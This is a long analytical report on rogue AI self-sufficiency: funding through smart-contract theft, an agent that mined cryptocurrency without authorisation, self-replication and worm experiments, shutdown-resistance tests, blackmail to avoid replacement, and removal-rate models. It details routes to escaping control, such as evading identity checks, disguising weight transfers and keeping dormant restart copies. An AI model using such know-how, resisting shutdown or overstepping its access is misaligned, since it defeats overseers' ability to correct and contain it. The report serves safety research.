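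To address this, the second experiment, on 3 October 2025, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two profitable flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw.

That narrowly meets the break-even condition, since the $3,476 cost already includes the model's computing. But the agents had searched six months' worth of new contracts on a single blockchain, after the researchers had filtered out those with little money or no public code. Spread over six months, $3,694 is about 84 cents an hour. An instance funding itself through such thefts would have to search more widely or find flaws that others had missed. It would also have to act quickly, since a real thief used the second flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it.

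The simulation also made theft easier by giving each agent a million units of the blockchain's own currency to spend on its attempts. An escaped instance with no funds could not carry out thefts that require a large starting balance. On the other hand, the models tested are now a year old, and the study predicted that the cost of finding each flaw would fall sharply as agents wasted less effort on sound contracts. Owners can use the same agents to find and repair flaws before anyone steals from them, so it isn't clear that a lone thief's takings will keep rising.

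An instance may also take computing power directly. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that this happened during the training of an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred, the team checked the training records and found that they coincided with times when the agent was running code. The agent had diverted processors to mining and, in one case, opened a hidden connection to an outside machine, although the tasks and their instructions called for neither.

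The primary account of the AI agent ROME supports the claim that it mined cryptocurrency, but not the claim in Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) that it escaped. ROME was still running on its developer's machines, and the paper doesn't report how much it earned or any sign that it could have spent the proceeds. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, which suggests a purpose, but an agent rewarded for using tools may also do something that looks purposeful by accident.

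Mining cryptocurrency would be a poor way for an escaped instance to pay for rented processors, because if a processor could earn more by mining than by being rented out, its owner would mine with it. Mining makes sense only on processors that somebody else pays for, and an instance with access to those would probably do better to run itself on them. Taking over outside machines for that purpose would mainly require the instance to hack them and copy itself onto them.

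### Accounts, payments and suspicious customers

Money helps an agent only if someone will accept it. In Qu and colleagues' scheme, an agent that can cover its own costs is at the second of four levels. It still depends on a particular server or on an account tied to a verified identity, and whoever controls that server or account can stop it, however much money it has. An agent at the third level can restart itself elsewhere, and one at the fourth can also change its methods when conditions change.

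Banks and many cloud companies ask customers to prove who they are. A cryptocurrency wallet requires no such proof, because whoever holds its secret key controls the money. Qu and colleagues point out that some sellers of model access and servers accept cryptocurrency. An instance might also persuade a person to open an account for it under a harmless pretext. Identity checks are an obstacle, but an instance may need only one supplier that skips them or does them badly.

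These tests measure the obstacles only in part, because none of them makes the agent pass a real company's checks. The identity check that every RepliBench model failed was part of a test with simulated services. The freelance benchmark doesn't require the agent to open accounts, and the smart-contract simulator doesn't include an exchange that might refuse to convert stolen coins into ordinary money.

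Incidents provide some mixed evidence about real defences. Alibaba Cloud's monitoring caught ROME, although the team then took some time to work out that its own agent was responsible. The agent that invented identities in the British evaluation successfully used them on real websites, although accounts there were presumably much easier to get than a bank account or a large server.

ROME may also have been easy to detect, because mining has recognisable traffic and there was no good reason for it on a training server. An escaped instance that rented processors to run a language model would look like many paying customers. A provider would have to notice something else, such as an implausible company, a disputed payment or an account that no human seems to use. Qu and colleagues recommend watching for unusual patterns of automated purchasing and requiring proof of a human customer in sensitive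 cases. Watching for unusual purchasing is likely to produce many false alarms, because legitimate businesses increasingly use agents to buy things too.

They also argue that central control by governments and cloud companies would affect how common self-sovereign agents are, but could not prevent them altogether. This is probably true, and it matters if one surviving agent is enough to do great harm. But the possibility that such an agent could exist somewhere gives little reason to expect that a particular instance, with no money and no practice, would get past the checks before someone noticed it.

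### Traces and small sums

The money an instance obtains leaves records. Blockchains are public, so investigators can follow stolen coins from wallet to wallet, and an exchange can freeze them when the instance tries to sell them. Freelance platforms keep the names and bank details of the people they pay. Stopping every theft may be hard, but the instance still has to spend the money on computing power, which has far fewer sellers than theft has possible victims. Each extra copy the instance pays for creates more records, and investigators may need only one record to find a server.

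The usual reply is that the sums can be too small for anyone to pursue. Renting one H100 costs $1,800 a month, an ordinary bill for a small software company. Small victims may not complain. When Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of the two flawed contracts, one never answered and they could not find a way to contact the other. The flaws were worth $1,847 on average, enough to rent one H100 for a month.

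That reply works much better for a small model than for a large one. A 10-trillion-weight model, at the top of the range, would need 160 processors at $288,000 a month, and the seller would probably contact a new customer with no history who placed such an order. An instance of a large model could leave a small one running in its place, but the small one would be less capable of work, theft and everything else. As small models improve and processors get cheaper, more capable instances will be able to run on little money. For now, an instance that can run on sums nobody would investigate is probably one of the weaker ones.

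## Copying itself to other machines

An instance that has rented or broken into a server still has to install itself there. It must move a very large file, add the software the model needs, start the model, connect a harness to it, and notice when any step fails. RepliBench and the ARC Evals pilot tested such steps separately. Since 2024, several research groups have had agents attempt the whole process in one run.

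### What a complete copy contains

A complete copy includes the weights, a harness and instructions about what to do next. Without instructions, the model and harness will stay idle because no user will prompt them. The copy also has to be running and able to act without the original.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, under which the copy must do everything the original does and keep running if the original stops. The study, done at Fudan University in Shanghai, therefore mostly left out closed models, because their copies would still depend on the developer's servers.

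In practice, researchers count successes a little more generously. Pan and colleagues count a trial as successful if the model and the agent program are running on the new machine and answer queries. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, usually counted a copy once its model answered. Neither rule requires the copy to do anything further, such as making another copy.

The tests also differ in how much of the work the researchers do beforehand.

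| Type of test | What the researchers provide | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Access given | A machine that the agent is allowed to use | Install and start the copy |
| Break-in | The address of a machine with a weakness | Get in, then install and start the copy |
| Open search | A network with no list of targets | Find machines, get in, then install and start the copy |

### With access given

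Fudan's first study tested two open-weight models with ten trials each. According to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?*, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 50% of its trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 90%. The larger study, from March 2025, tested 32 models with ten trials each, and 11 of them succeeded at least once.

The agents in the larger study worked on one physical server in containers, which are isolated environments that behave like separate computers. The researchers told each agent to replicate itself but not how, and nobody intervened after that. The agent had to log in to the target, transfer its weights and harness, install whatever was missing, and start the model and the harness. The larger models had two hours to do this.

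The smallest model that replicated itself had 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a personal computer, and succeeded in 10% of trials. A model with 123 billion weights succeeded in 70%. Air and colleagues cite the same rate for a model with 32 billion, so success did not depend on size alone. Pan and colleagues saw replication only in models that averaged above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability. With only ten trials per model, a few of the 21 models that scored zero may have been able to replicate occasionally.

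OpenAI and Google had reported much worse results from their own replication tests, and the reasons for the difference are not entirely clear. Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* shows that the companies had agents install a small open-weight model, whereas Fudan's agents had to install the model they ran on, which made its test stricter in that respect. But Fudan's agents logged in to an imitation of a cloud provider's service on the local network, where they were unlikely to be refused access. The harness may also have helped, since it prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and to list what was still missing. The paper calls this harness generic, while the web page says it was optimised to draw out as much ability as possible.

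Pan and colleagues also describe runs that succeeded despite missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space. In another scenario, an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people planned to shut it down, and copied itself without being explicitly told to. These cases show that such behaviour is possible but give little evidence of how common it is.

The study showed that small models could install copies of themselves by early 2025. However, the agents had a login, permission and an order to copy themselves, which makes the task closer to system administration than to escape. Fudan University prominently quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads a French AI safety centre, as saying that AI had crossed a red line, but that seems too strong for the main result.

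The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model has a motive to copy itself. Its replication test includes a new scenario in which the agent has limited resources and faces a continuing threat of termination. The report covers 13 models with up to a trillion weights, seven open and six closed.

Such a scenario tests whether a model will copy itself as well as whether it can, and the results are easy to misread. When a model has information that it will be terminated and the means to copy itself, copying is a rather obvious response. In a related 2025 experiment by Zhang and others, which Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure. They had access to a cluster of machines managed by software that normally starts and stops copies of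 programs, so copying would have been unusually easy. The result is a reason to worry about what agents do with the access they already have, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could get that access.

### Breaking in first

Fudan's Nuwa preprint (2026) added a break-in. The researchers put three servers on one network and planted a flaw for the agent to exploit, so the agent had a guaranteed way in and did not have to search the internet for a suitable machine.

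Palisade's May 2026 study is the most informative test of this kind. Air and colleagues ran over 1,000 trials, most of them with the agent in one container and a vulnerable web application in another. In the prompt, they named the target, gave its address and told the agent to break in and install a working copy. The agent had to find the flaw itself and choose how to transfer and start the model.

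The test setup also made the task easier in many other ways. Each application had one simple, common flaw, and exploiting it led to login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely store where an attacker could find them this way. The account had full administrator rights. The target already had suitable processors and enough disk space, and it had no web firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no intrusion detection. The table gives the results for one target application.

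| Model | Weights it installed | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

Palisade's headline rates leave out runs in which the model refused. This is reasonable for measuring capability, since an instance that has already decided to copy itself will not refuse to do so. But the exclusion makes a large difference for some models, as GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of its runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 62%. Presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety test could overcome these refusals.

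Which model's weights were copied matters more than the refusals. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, it left behind a running copy of Qwen3.5-122B, a weaker model. That copy would then have had to attack the next machine itself, and Qwen's success rate was 19%. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore measures how well it can break into an easy target and install a large model there, not the rate at which it can spread. Under Fudan's definition, these runs would not count as self-replication.

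Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single processor, had the same success rate as GPT-5.4 but on a different task, so the result is weak support for Air and colleagues' claim that it already matches GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had to install the larger Qwen model, whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and it used a different harness. The samples are also small. GPT-5.4's 12 successes in 36 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 50%.

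The records of where each run failed are more revealing than the totals.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Gained full control of the target | Transferred the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 |

Opus 4 broke in every time. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% over nine months of releases, almost entirely because later releases were better at installing and starting the model after the break-in. The break-in was too easy to distinguish one generation from the next, so the rates are weak evidence of how these models would do against a well-protected server. They do suggest that the best models now have little trouble with installation, where most models failed in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger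 models since.

After breaking in, the Qwen agents' most common problems were running out of context and transfers timing out. A better harness might fix both without any change to the model.

### Three hops in under three hours

A copy is more worrying if it can copy itself again. Researchers at Fudan had already described an agent that copied itself and told the copy to do the same, but that agent didn't have to break into a machine at each step. Palisade tested chains in which every new copy had to hack into the next machine.

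In the laboratory version, the researchers saved each successful copy and restarted it against a new target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs on the first hop, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, again excluding refusals. The targets had different flaws, so the decline does not necessarily mean the copies got worse.

The more realistic version used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and then did not intervene. At each hop, the agent broke into the next machine, copied its weights and harness there, passed on the original prompt and started the new copy. It completed three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

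This meets every part of the definition of a complete copy, including the requirement to act. But the agent never had to choose a target, because the researchers had set up each machine so that the same name always led to the next one. Every target also had a suitable processor and a planted flaw. One completed chain shows only that such a chain is possible. If each hop had an independent 33% chance of success, an agent that tried each hop once would complete all three about 4% of the time.

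In some runs the agent worked out, unprompted, that Hugging Face offered the same model to the public, and it downloaded the weights from there instead of transferring them from its own machine. Opus 4.6 did this most often. For an agent built on an open-weight model, moving the weights, which is the hardest part of copying to hide, may therefore look like an ordinary download.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert who said self-replication was "no longer a purely theoretical capability". The article presents the study mainly as evidence about the future of hacking tools, and much less as a case of AI escaping human control. That reading is fair because people set the goal, chose the targets and paid for the machines.

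### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade also provides an interactive simulator of how copies might spread. Users set the number of targets, the network speed, the time period and the chance that an attempt succeeds. The simulator is associated with a projection of 13,000 copies in twelve hours.

Simple doubling comes close to this figure. Suppose that each copy makes one attempt at a time, that an attempt takes time T whether or not it works, and that it succeeds with probability s. Starting from one instance, the expected number after time t is

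copies = (1 + s)^(t/T).

If every attempt succeeds, the population doubles each time. To reach 13,000 in twelve hours, it must double every 53 minutes, which is almost exactly the pace of the three-hop chain. The next table uses the same pace and varies only the chance of success.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected copies after twelve hours |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13,000 |
| 33% | About 50 |
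| 19% | About 11 |
| 6% | About 2 |

At the success rate Palisade measured for Qwen3.6-27B, the projection falls from thousands of machines to about 50. Even this is generous, because it assumes there is always another suitable machine to attack. In the full projection, the last doubling would need about 6,500 new machines, each reachable, vulnerable and with a large enough processor. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test it.

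Transfer times would also slow the spread. Sending 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. And the simulator's settings do not include defenders who find copies and shut them down.

The 13,000 is therefore an upper limit only for copies that take about 53 minutes to make, and a faster agent could exceed it. Air and colleagues found that one replication took between 30 and 60 minutes. Perfect doubling every 30 minutes would give nearly 17 million copies in the same period. That figure is absurd, which is a good reason not to treat any figure from pure doubling as a forecast.

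### Finding its own targets

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine. The researchers kept it inside a sealed network and withheld important details of its design.

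The network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual servers, workstations and small connected devices. The researchers started one agent on one machine, without a map of the network or information about its weaknesses. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single processor. In 15 seven-day runs, the agents on average identified the flaw on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started new agents on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

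This comes closer to an open search than Palisade's test, but the search was short because every machine had at least one planted flaw, could be reached from all the others, and ran no defensive software. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would have a few vulnerable machines scattered among many protected ones.

The researchers had also designed the agent to spread. Early versions kept making mistakes when they installed themselves, so the researchers added ready-made tools for packaging and starting a copy. With those tools, agents successfully installed themselves on 88% of the machines they controlled. An escaped instance would have to bring such tools along or write them. Modern coding agents might well manage that, but the researchers did not test it.

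Most of the 20.4 copies were incomplete. Only five of the 33 machines were supposed to have a processor that could run the model. An agent on any other machine would send its requests to a model elsewhere, so the worm could occupy small devices, but those copies would depend on a few larger machines. In the main runs, every agent used a shared pool of processors that the researchers supplied, so the model never had to spread. Guan and colleagues tested copying the model separately, with real processors, and 68.8% of 32 attempts produced a full copy that included the model.

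Attempts to take control of a machine succeeded 44% of the time, and most failures came from faulty attack code rather than a bad plan. The agents compensated by retrying, with different copies attacking the same machine and sharing the passwords they found. If attempts were independent, five would have a 94% chance of at least one success. Yet the agents still did not control about 30% of the machines after a week, which suggests that some machines withstood repeated attacks.

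Three further machines had weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended. When given the published information about these weaknesses, the agents took control in 41 of 67 attempts. An instance running on old weights can therefore exploit new vulnerabilities as long as it can read about them.

The worm took about five days to reach half of a small network, while WannaCry, an ordinary worm, hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. It was slow because each target required hundreds of model requests. *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester, judges that this version would probably have been easy to detect in a real company because it moved slowly and did little to hide. The researchers deliberately left out concealment features, so this is weak evidence about how easy a more careful design would be to detect.

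### A large model on a defended network

None of these experiments shows a frontier-size model fully copying its own weights, on a defended network, to hardware it found for itself. Each of these conditions is difficult to meet for a different reason, and some may become easier sooner than others.

The effect of defences is the hardest part to judge. Palisade and Guan's group included no defenders in their tests, and Fudan's larger study gave its agents the access they needed. The July 2026 incidents involved real companies with real security, but the agents did not install copies of their model on the machines they entered.

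Suitable hardware is scarcer than vulnerable machines. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers exposed to the internet have processors that could run even their models. An agent with money could rent a machine instead of breaking into one.

The last condition is much harder for a closed frontier model to meet because of its size. The largest models that copied their own weights in the Fudan and Palisade results had a little over 120 billion weights. A model with 10 trillion weights at one byte each, the size used earlier to estimate rents, would take about 22 hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The instance would have to steal the weights before sending them, and the copy would then need some 20 connected servers to run.

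If the instance left a smaller model in its place, as Palisade's Claude and GPT agents did, that copy might be too weak to break into the next well-protected machine. Air and colleagues mention another option, distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. A distilled copy could have the same problem.

The most likely next step is for an agent to copy a large open-weight model. Kimi K2, one of the models in the Shanghai report, has a trillion weights, which are public, so the agent would not have to steal them. Stored at half a byte each, they would fit on one eight-processor server and take a little over an hour to transfer at the same speed. An agent that can install 120 billion weights could probably install a trillion if it had such a server. Finding a poorly guarded one that nobody would miss may be harder than installing the model.

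## Surviving attempts to remove it

People use "evading shutdown" for two different abilities. One is interfering with an off switch the agent can reach, such as a script on the machine where it is working. The other is keeping copies of itself running while people search many networks for them. An agent that is good at the first could still be very bad at the second. Most experiments concern the off switch, and they are better evidence of whether an agent tends to resist shutdown than of how capable it is of surviving.

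### Interfering with an off switch

In 2025 Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to fetch and solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. A model counted as resisting if it got around the shutdown and kept answering. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3's rate fell to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instructions put shutdown above everything else.

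Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argued in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that the models had conflicting orders, including one to finish the problems, and that nobody had made clear which came first. With colleagues at Google DeepMind, they built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each set of instructions.

| What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which the model complied |
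|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The 7% reflects strict scoring, since even saving its work before shutting down counted against the model. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. All three models also complied under the original instructions when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no instructions about shutdown and failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

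BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week student project, repeated part of Palisade's experiment using Palisade's code. In 100 runs, o4-mini resisted shutdown about 15% of the time despite an instruction to allow it, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted when given the clearer instructions.

These results are strong evidence against a survival instinct, and Palisade's researchers largely agree that the models were trying to finish their task. They are weaker evidence that the problem is solved. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 instances in a fleet of a million. The results also depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. Palisade's attempts at clearer instructions worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the test.

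One reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that wanting to finish a task is itself the worry, because being switched off interferes with almost any goal. The reply was that a line in the prompt can override a goal that came from the prompt, but may not override one the model keeps across contexts. Another reader cited an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid replacement, even without an assigned goal. Anthropic suspected several causes, including the models' distrust of the set-up.

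This dispute matters less than it might seem when an instance is uncontrolled, because its operators cannot currently correct it. A better-worded instruction may come too late, whatever the instance's original reason for resisting.

Thorstad gives several reasons for caution about Palisade's results. Palisade tested only one task, which involved no serious harm, clearer instructions removed the resistance to shutdown, and most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4. The last reason is less reassuring if one instance of one model could be enough to do irreversible harm. But he is right that refusing to abandon a maths quiz is poor evidence of what a model would do if continuing meant a catastrophe.

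The most extensive recent test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), covers more ordinary work. It inserted requests to stop into records of agents' programming and command-line tasks, then asked seven models to respond, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. Overall, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The table covers command-line tasks, and its last column counts how often models stopped for one of 32 false requests hidden in files or data.

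| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

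Some refusals are therefore sensible caution about where an order came from, but some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on, often saying that they had work to finish. Without the signature check, the agent silently continued its task in 77% of the failures.

Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get full marks on their test. They also blocked any commands that agents proposed after a request to stop, so refusing had no effect. Palisade's models did have to get past a real script, but it was within their reach and poorly protected. In all these tests, the researchers could end the run at any time.

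### Copies made and copies removed

Outlasting defenders is a race between copying and removal. Suppose each running copy makes new copies at an average rate of b a day, and defenders find and shut down copies at a removal rate of d a day. Let q be the probability that the line started by one copy eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to that copy is either removal, with probability d/(b + d), or copying, with probability b/(b + d). Removal ends the line. Copying leaves two copies, and both of their lines must then die out. So

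q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q².

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. If b is no greater than d, the line is certain to die out. If b is greater than d, a line that starts from one copy survives indefinitely with probability 1 − d/b, and a line that starts from n copies survives indefinitely with probability 1 − (d/b)ⁿ.

The table keeps b at 0.3, which means that a copy makes a new one every three or four days.

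| Removal rate per day | Average life of a copy | Lasting line from one copy | Lasting line from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 days | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 5 days | 33% | 98% |
| 0.27 | 3.7 days | 10% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 days | 0% | 0% |

At a removal rate of 0.2, a single copy has a one in three chance of surviving, while a group of ten is almost certain to survive. A lone instance is most vulnerable at the start. Of the lines that die out at these rates, about 84% do so in the first ten days and 98% in the first thirty. Defenders who remove the only copy in its first week eliminate the line, but removing one copy out of a thousand has almost no effect.

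An instance meets the threshold for this ability if it can make copies faster than defenders remove them for as long as the copies need to cause severe damage. That could be months, depending on what the copies are doing.

Earlier results suggest widely different values of b. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B that tried to copy itself once an hour, and succeeded one time in three as Palisade measured, would produce about eight new copies a day. To contain it, defenders would have to remove each copy within three hours on average. But that rate applies only while there are easy targets. An instance that needed 60 days to save a month's rent for each new server would have a b of about 0.017, and defenders could contain it even if they took almost two months on average to find and remove each copy.

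An AI may still spread even if most of its attempts to copy itself are blocked. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) uses a similar model, in which each agent tries to start b others and a control approves a fraction p of the attempts. The control contains the population only if p is below 1/b. If each agent makes ten attempts, a control that refuses 85% of them still lets each agent start an average of 1.5 others. A fixed limit on the total number of agents works at any approval rate, but only someone who controls all the machines can impose it.

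The simple model probably overestimates a lone copy's chances, because it assumes that a copy works as well alone as in a group. Some animals breed or defend themselves badly in small groups, so a population below a certain size shrinks. Biologists call this an Allee effect. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar claim about AI in its subtitle: "collaboration creates a population threshold for takeoff". Suppose copies work at half speed (b = 0.15) when there are fewer than ten of them, and the removal rate is 0.2. The chance that one copy founds a lasting line then falls from 33% to about 1.3%, while a group that starts with ten still has a 65% chance.

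Early help can get a population of rogue AIs past this stage. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is a speculative scenario with about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, too many to eliminate without closing most data centres. The incidents disclosed in 2026 include nothing like this. In the scenario, people deliberately release many of the first copies and give them money. An instance acting alone would have to survive the first weeks without such help.

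### Where the simple model fails

The model treats each removal as a separate event, but copies from the same weights may also share a harness, instructions and a cryptocurrency wallet. Defenders who learn to recognise one copy can search for the rest. Starting with ten copies is much less of an advantage if one discovery can expose all ten. At b = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the population grows by about 10% a day, so it needs 23 days to recover from a sweep that removes 90% of it. If such sweeps happened more often than that, the population would shrink, whatever its size.

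Defenders also improve with practice. If the removal rate began at 0.2 and rose by 0.002 a day, it would exceed the copying rate after 50 days, when the expected population, starting from one copy, would be only about twelve. But the copies may improve as well. When OpenAI repaired its package service in July 2026 and restarted its evaluations, agents were back on the internet the next day. It would be optimistic to assume that the removal rate only rises.

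Copying slows as suitable machines run out. Suppose there are 3,000 such machines and b falls in proportion to the share already occupied. Growth then stops at 1,000 copies, where copying and removal balance. The population survives at that size as long as copies can return to machines that defenders have cleaned. If defenders also fix the flaw that let the copy in, the supply of targets keeps shrinking and the population can die out.

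### Conficker and Emotet

Older malicious software gives some idea of real removal rates, which vary enormously. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before, but millions of owners had not installed the fix. A coalition of companies and researchers blocked the web addresses from which infected machines would have collected instructions. This left the worm's makers able to do little with it, but the machines stayed infected. Estimates of the peak range from several million machines to more than ten million, and six years later researchers at Delft University of Technology still counted nearly a million.

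The worm fell from ten million infected machines to one million in six years, a net decline of about 0.1% a day. If defenders removed AI copies that slowly, an instance could keep up its numbers if each copy made one new copy every two or three years. For most of that time the worm was only a nuisance and nobody was directing it, and it lasted partly because the owners of infected machines did not notice it.

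Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers under one group's control, that criminals used to install other malicious programs. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries took over its servers. They used those servers to send an update that deleted Emotet from infected machines in April. A very high removal rate was possible because Emotet depended on central servers. Yet Emotet returned in November, when another botnet began installing it.

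The people behind Emotet still had the software, and some of them were still free. An AI instance acting alone would have no people to restart it, but it could store its weights and memory with a small program set to restart it later. Defenders would have to find the dormant files as well as the running copies. If the instance used an open-weight model, defenders could never remove the weights from circulation and would have to look for its memory, its harness and whatever was set to restart it.

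### A much larger thing to hide

A large language model that spread as a computer worm would be very conspicuous. The Conficker worm took up less than a megabyte and ran on almost any unpatched Windows computer. The Qwen model that Palisade's agents installed has 119 gigabytes of weights, more than 100,000 times as much, and needs processors that few machines have.

The difference in hardware probably matters more than the difference in file size. The owner of an old office computer may not care what it does at night, but the owner of a processor that rents for $2.50 an hour is likely to notice when somebody else is using it heavily, because it draws more power and paying work slows down. Such processors are also concentrated in data centres with professional staff, so one cloud company that learned to recognise the copies could close hundreds of accounts in an afternoon.

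Running only the harness on small devices, as most agents in Guan and colleagues' worm did, would avoid some of these problems. But it creates regular traffic to the few machines that run the model, and removing those machines would disable the rest, much as losing its servers disabled Emotet.

An AI instance also has some advantages over ordinary malware. Downloading public weights and renting a server to run them look like normal business activity. An instance could read a security warning and change its behaviour, or answer a suspicious administrator's email. Conficker could do neither, so its makers had to write new versions to adapt it. These abilities could considerably lower the removal rate, particularly for copies that pay their bills and cause no trouble.

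Nobody appears to have measured how often competent defenders succeed in removing AI agents. In 2025, models did poorly on RepliBench's persistence tasks, which were among their worst results on the benchmark. METR judged that agents inside AI companies in early 2026 could not have kept a rogue deployment running through a high-priority effort to remove it. In the Shanghai replication test by Liu and colleagues, the threat of termination comes from an automated process that periodically shuts down running services to free resources. The process does not search for the agent, so surviving it would be weak evidence that an agent could survive a real search.

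### If removal has already failed

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the RAND research organisation, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world and threatened humanity or the government's survival. He looks only at measures with global reach that the country might take alone and at short notice.

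One way to try to remove the AI is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, the effect on computers is very uncertain, because buildings provide shielding, and a metal-clad building without windows can reduce the field tenfold. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people need to survive and to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

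Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would still disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services. It would also be hard, because the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses looks more practical, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level are headquartered in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep most of the internet working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine, and organise this without the internet.

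The remaining option is to release other AI tools against it. Some would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while others would find and delete its copies. In the growth model, the first kind lowers b and the second raises d. The second kind could have whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to find processors wherever it could, which might be a decisive advantage. But a tool independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative.

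He concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing a joint response in advance. His pessimism partly reflects his assumptions. He deliberately excluded local measures, such as isolating networks and cutting power to data centres, and assumed the AI could survive without human maintenance. Those assumptions suit a population of copies that already spreads faster than it can be removed, and a single new copy is far from that position.

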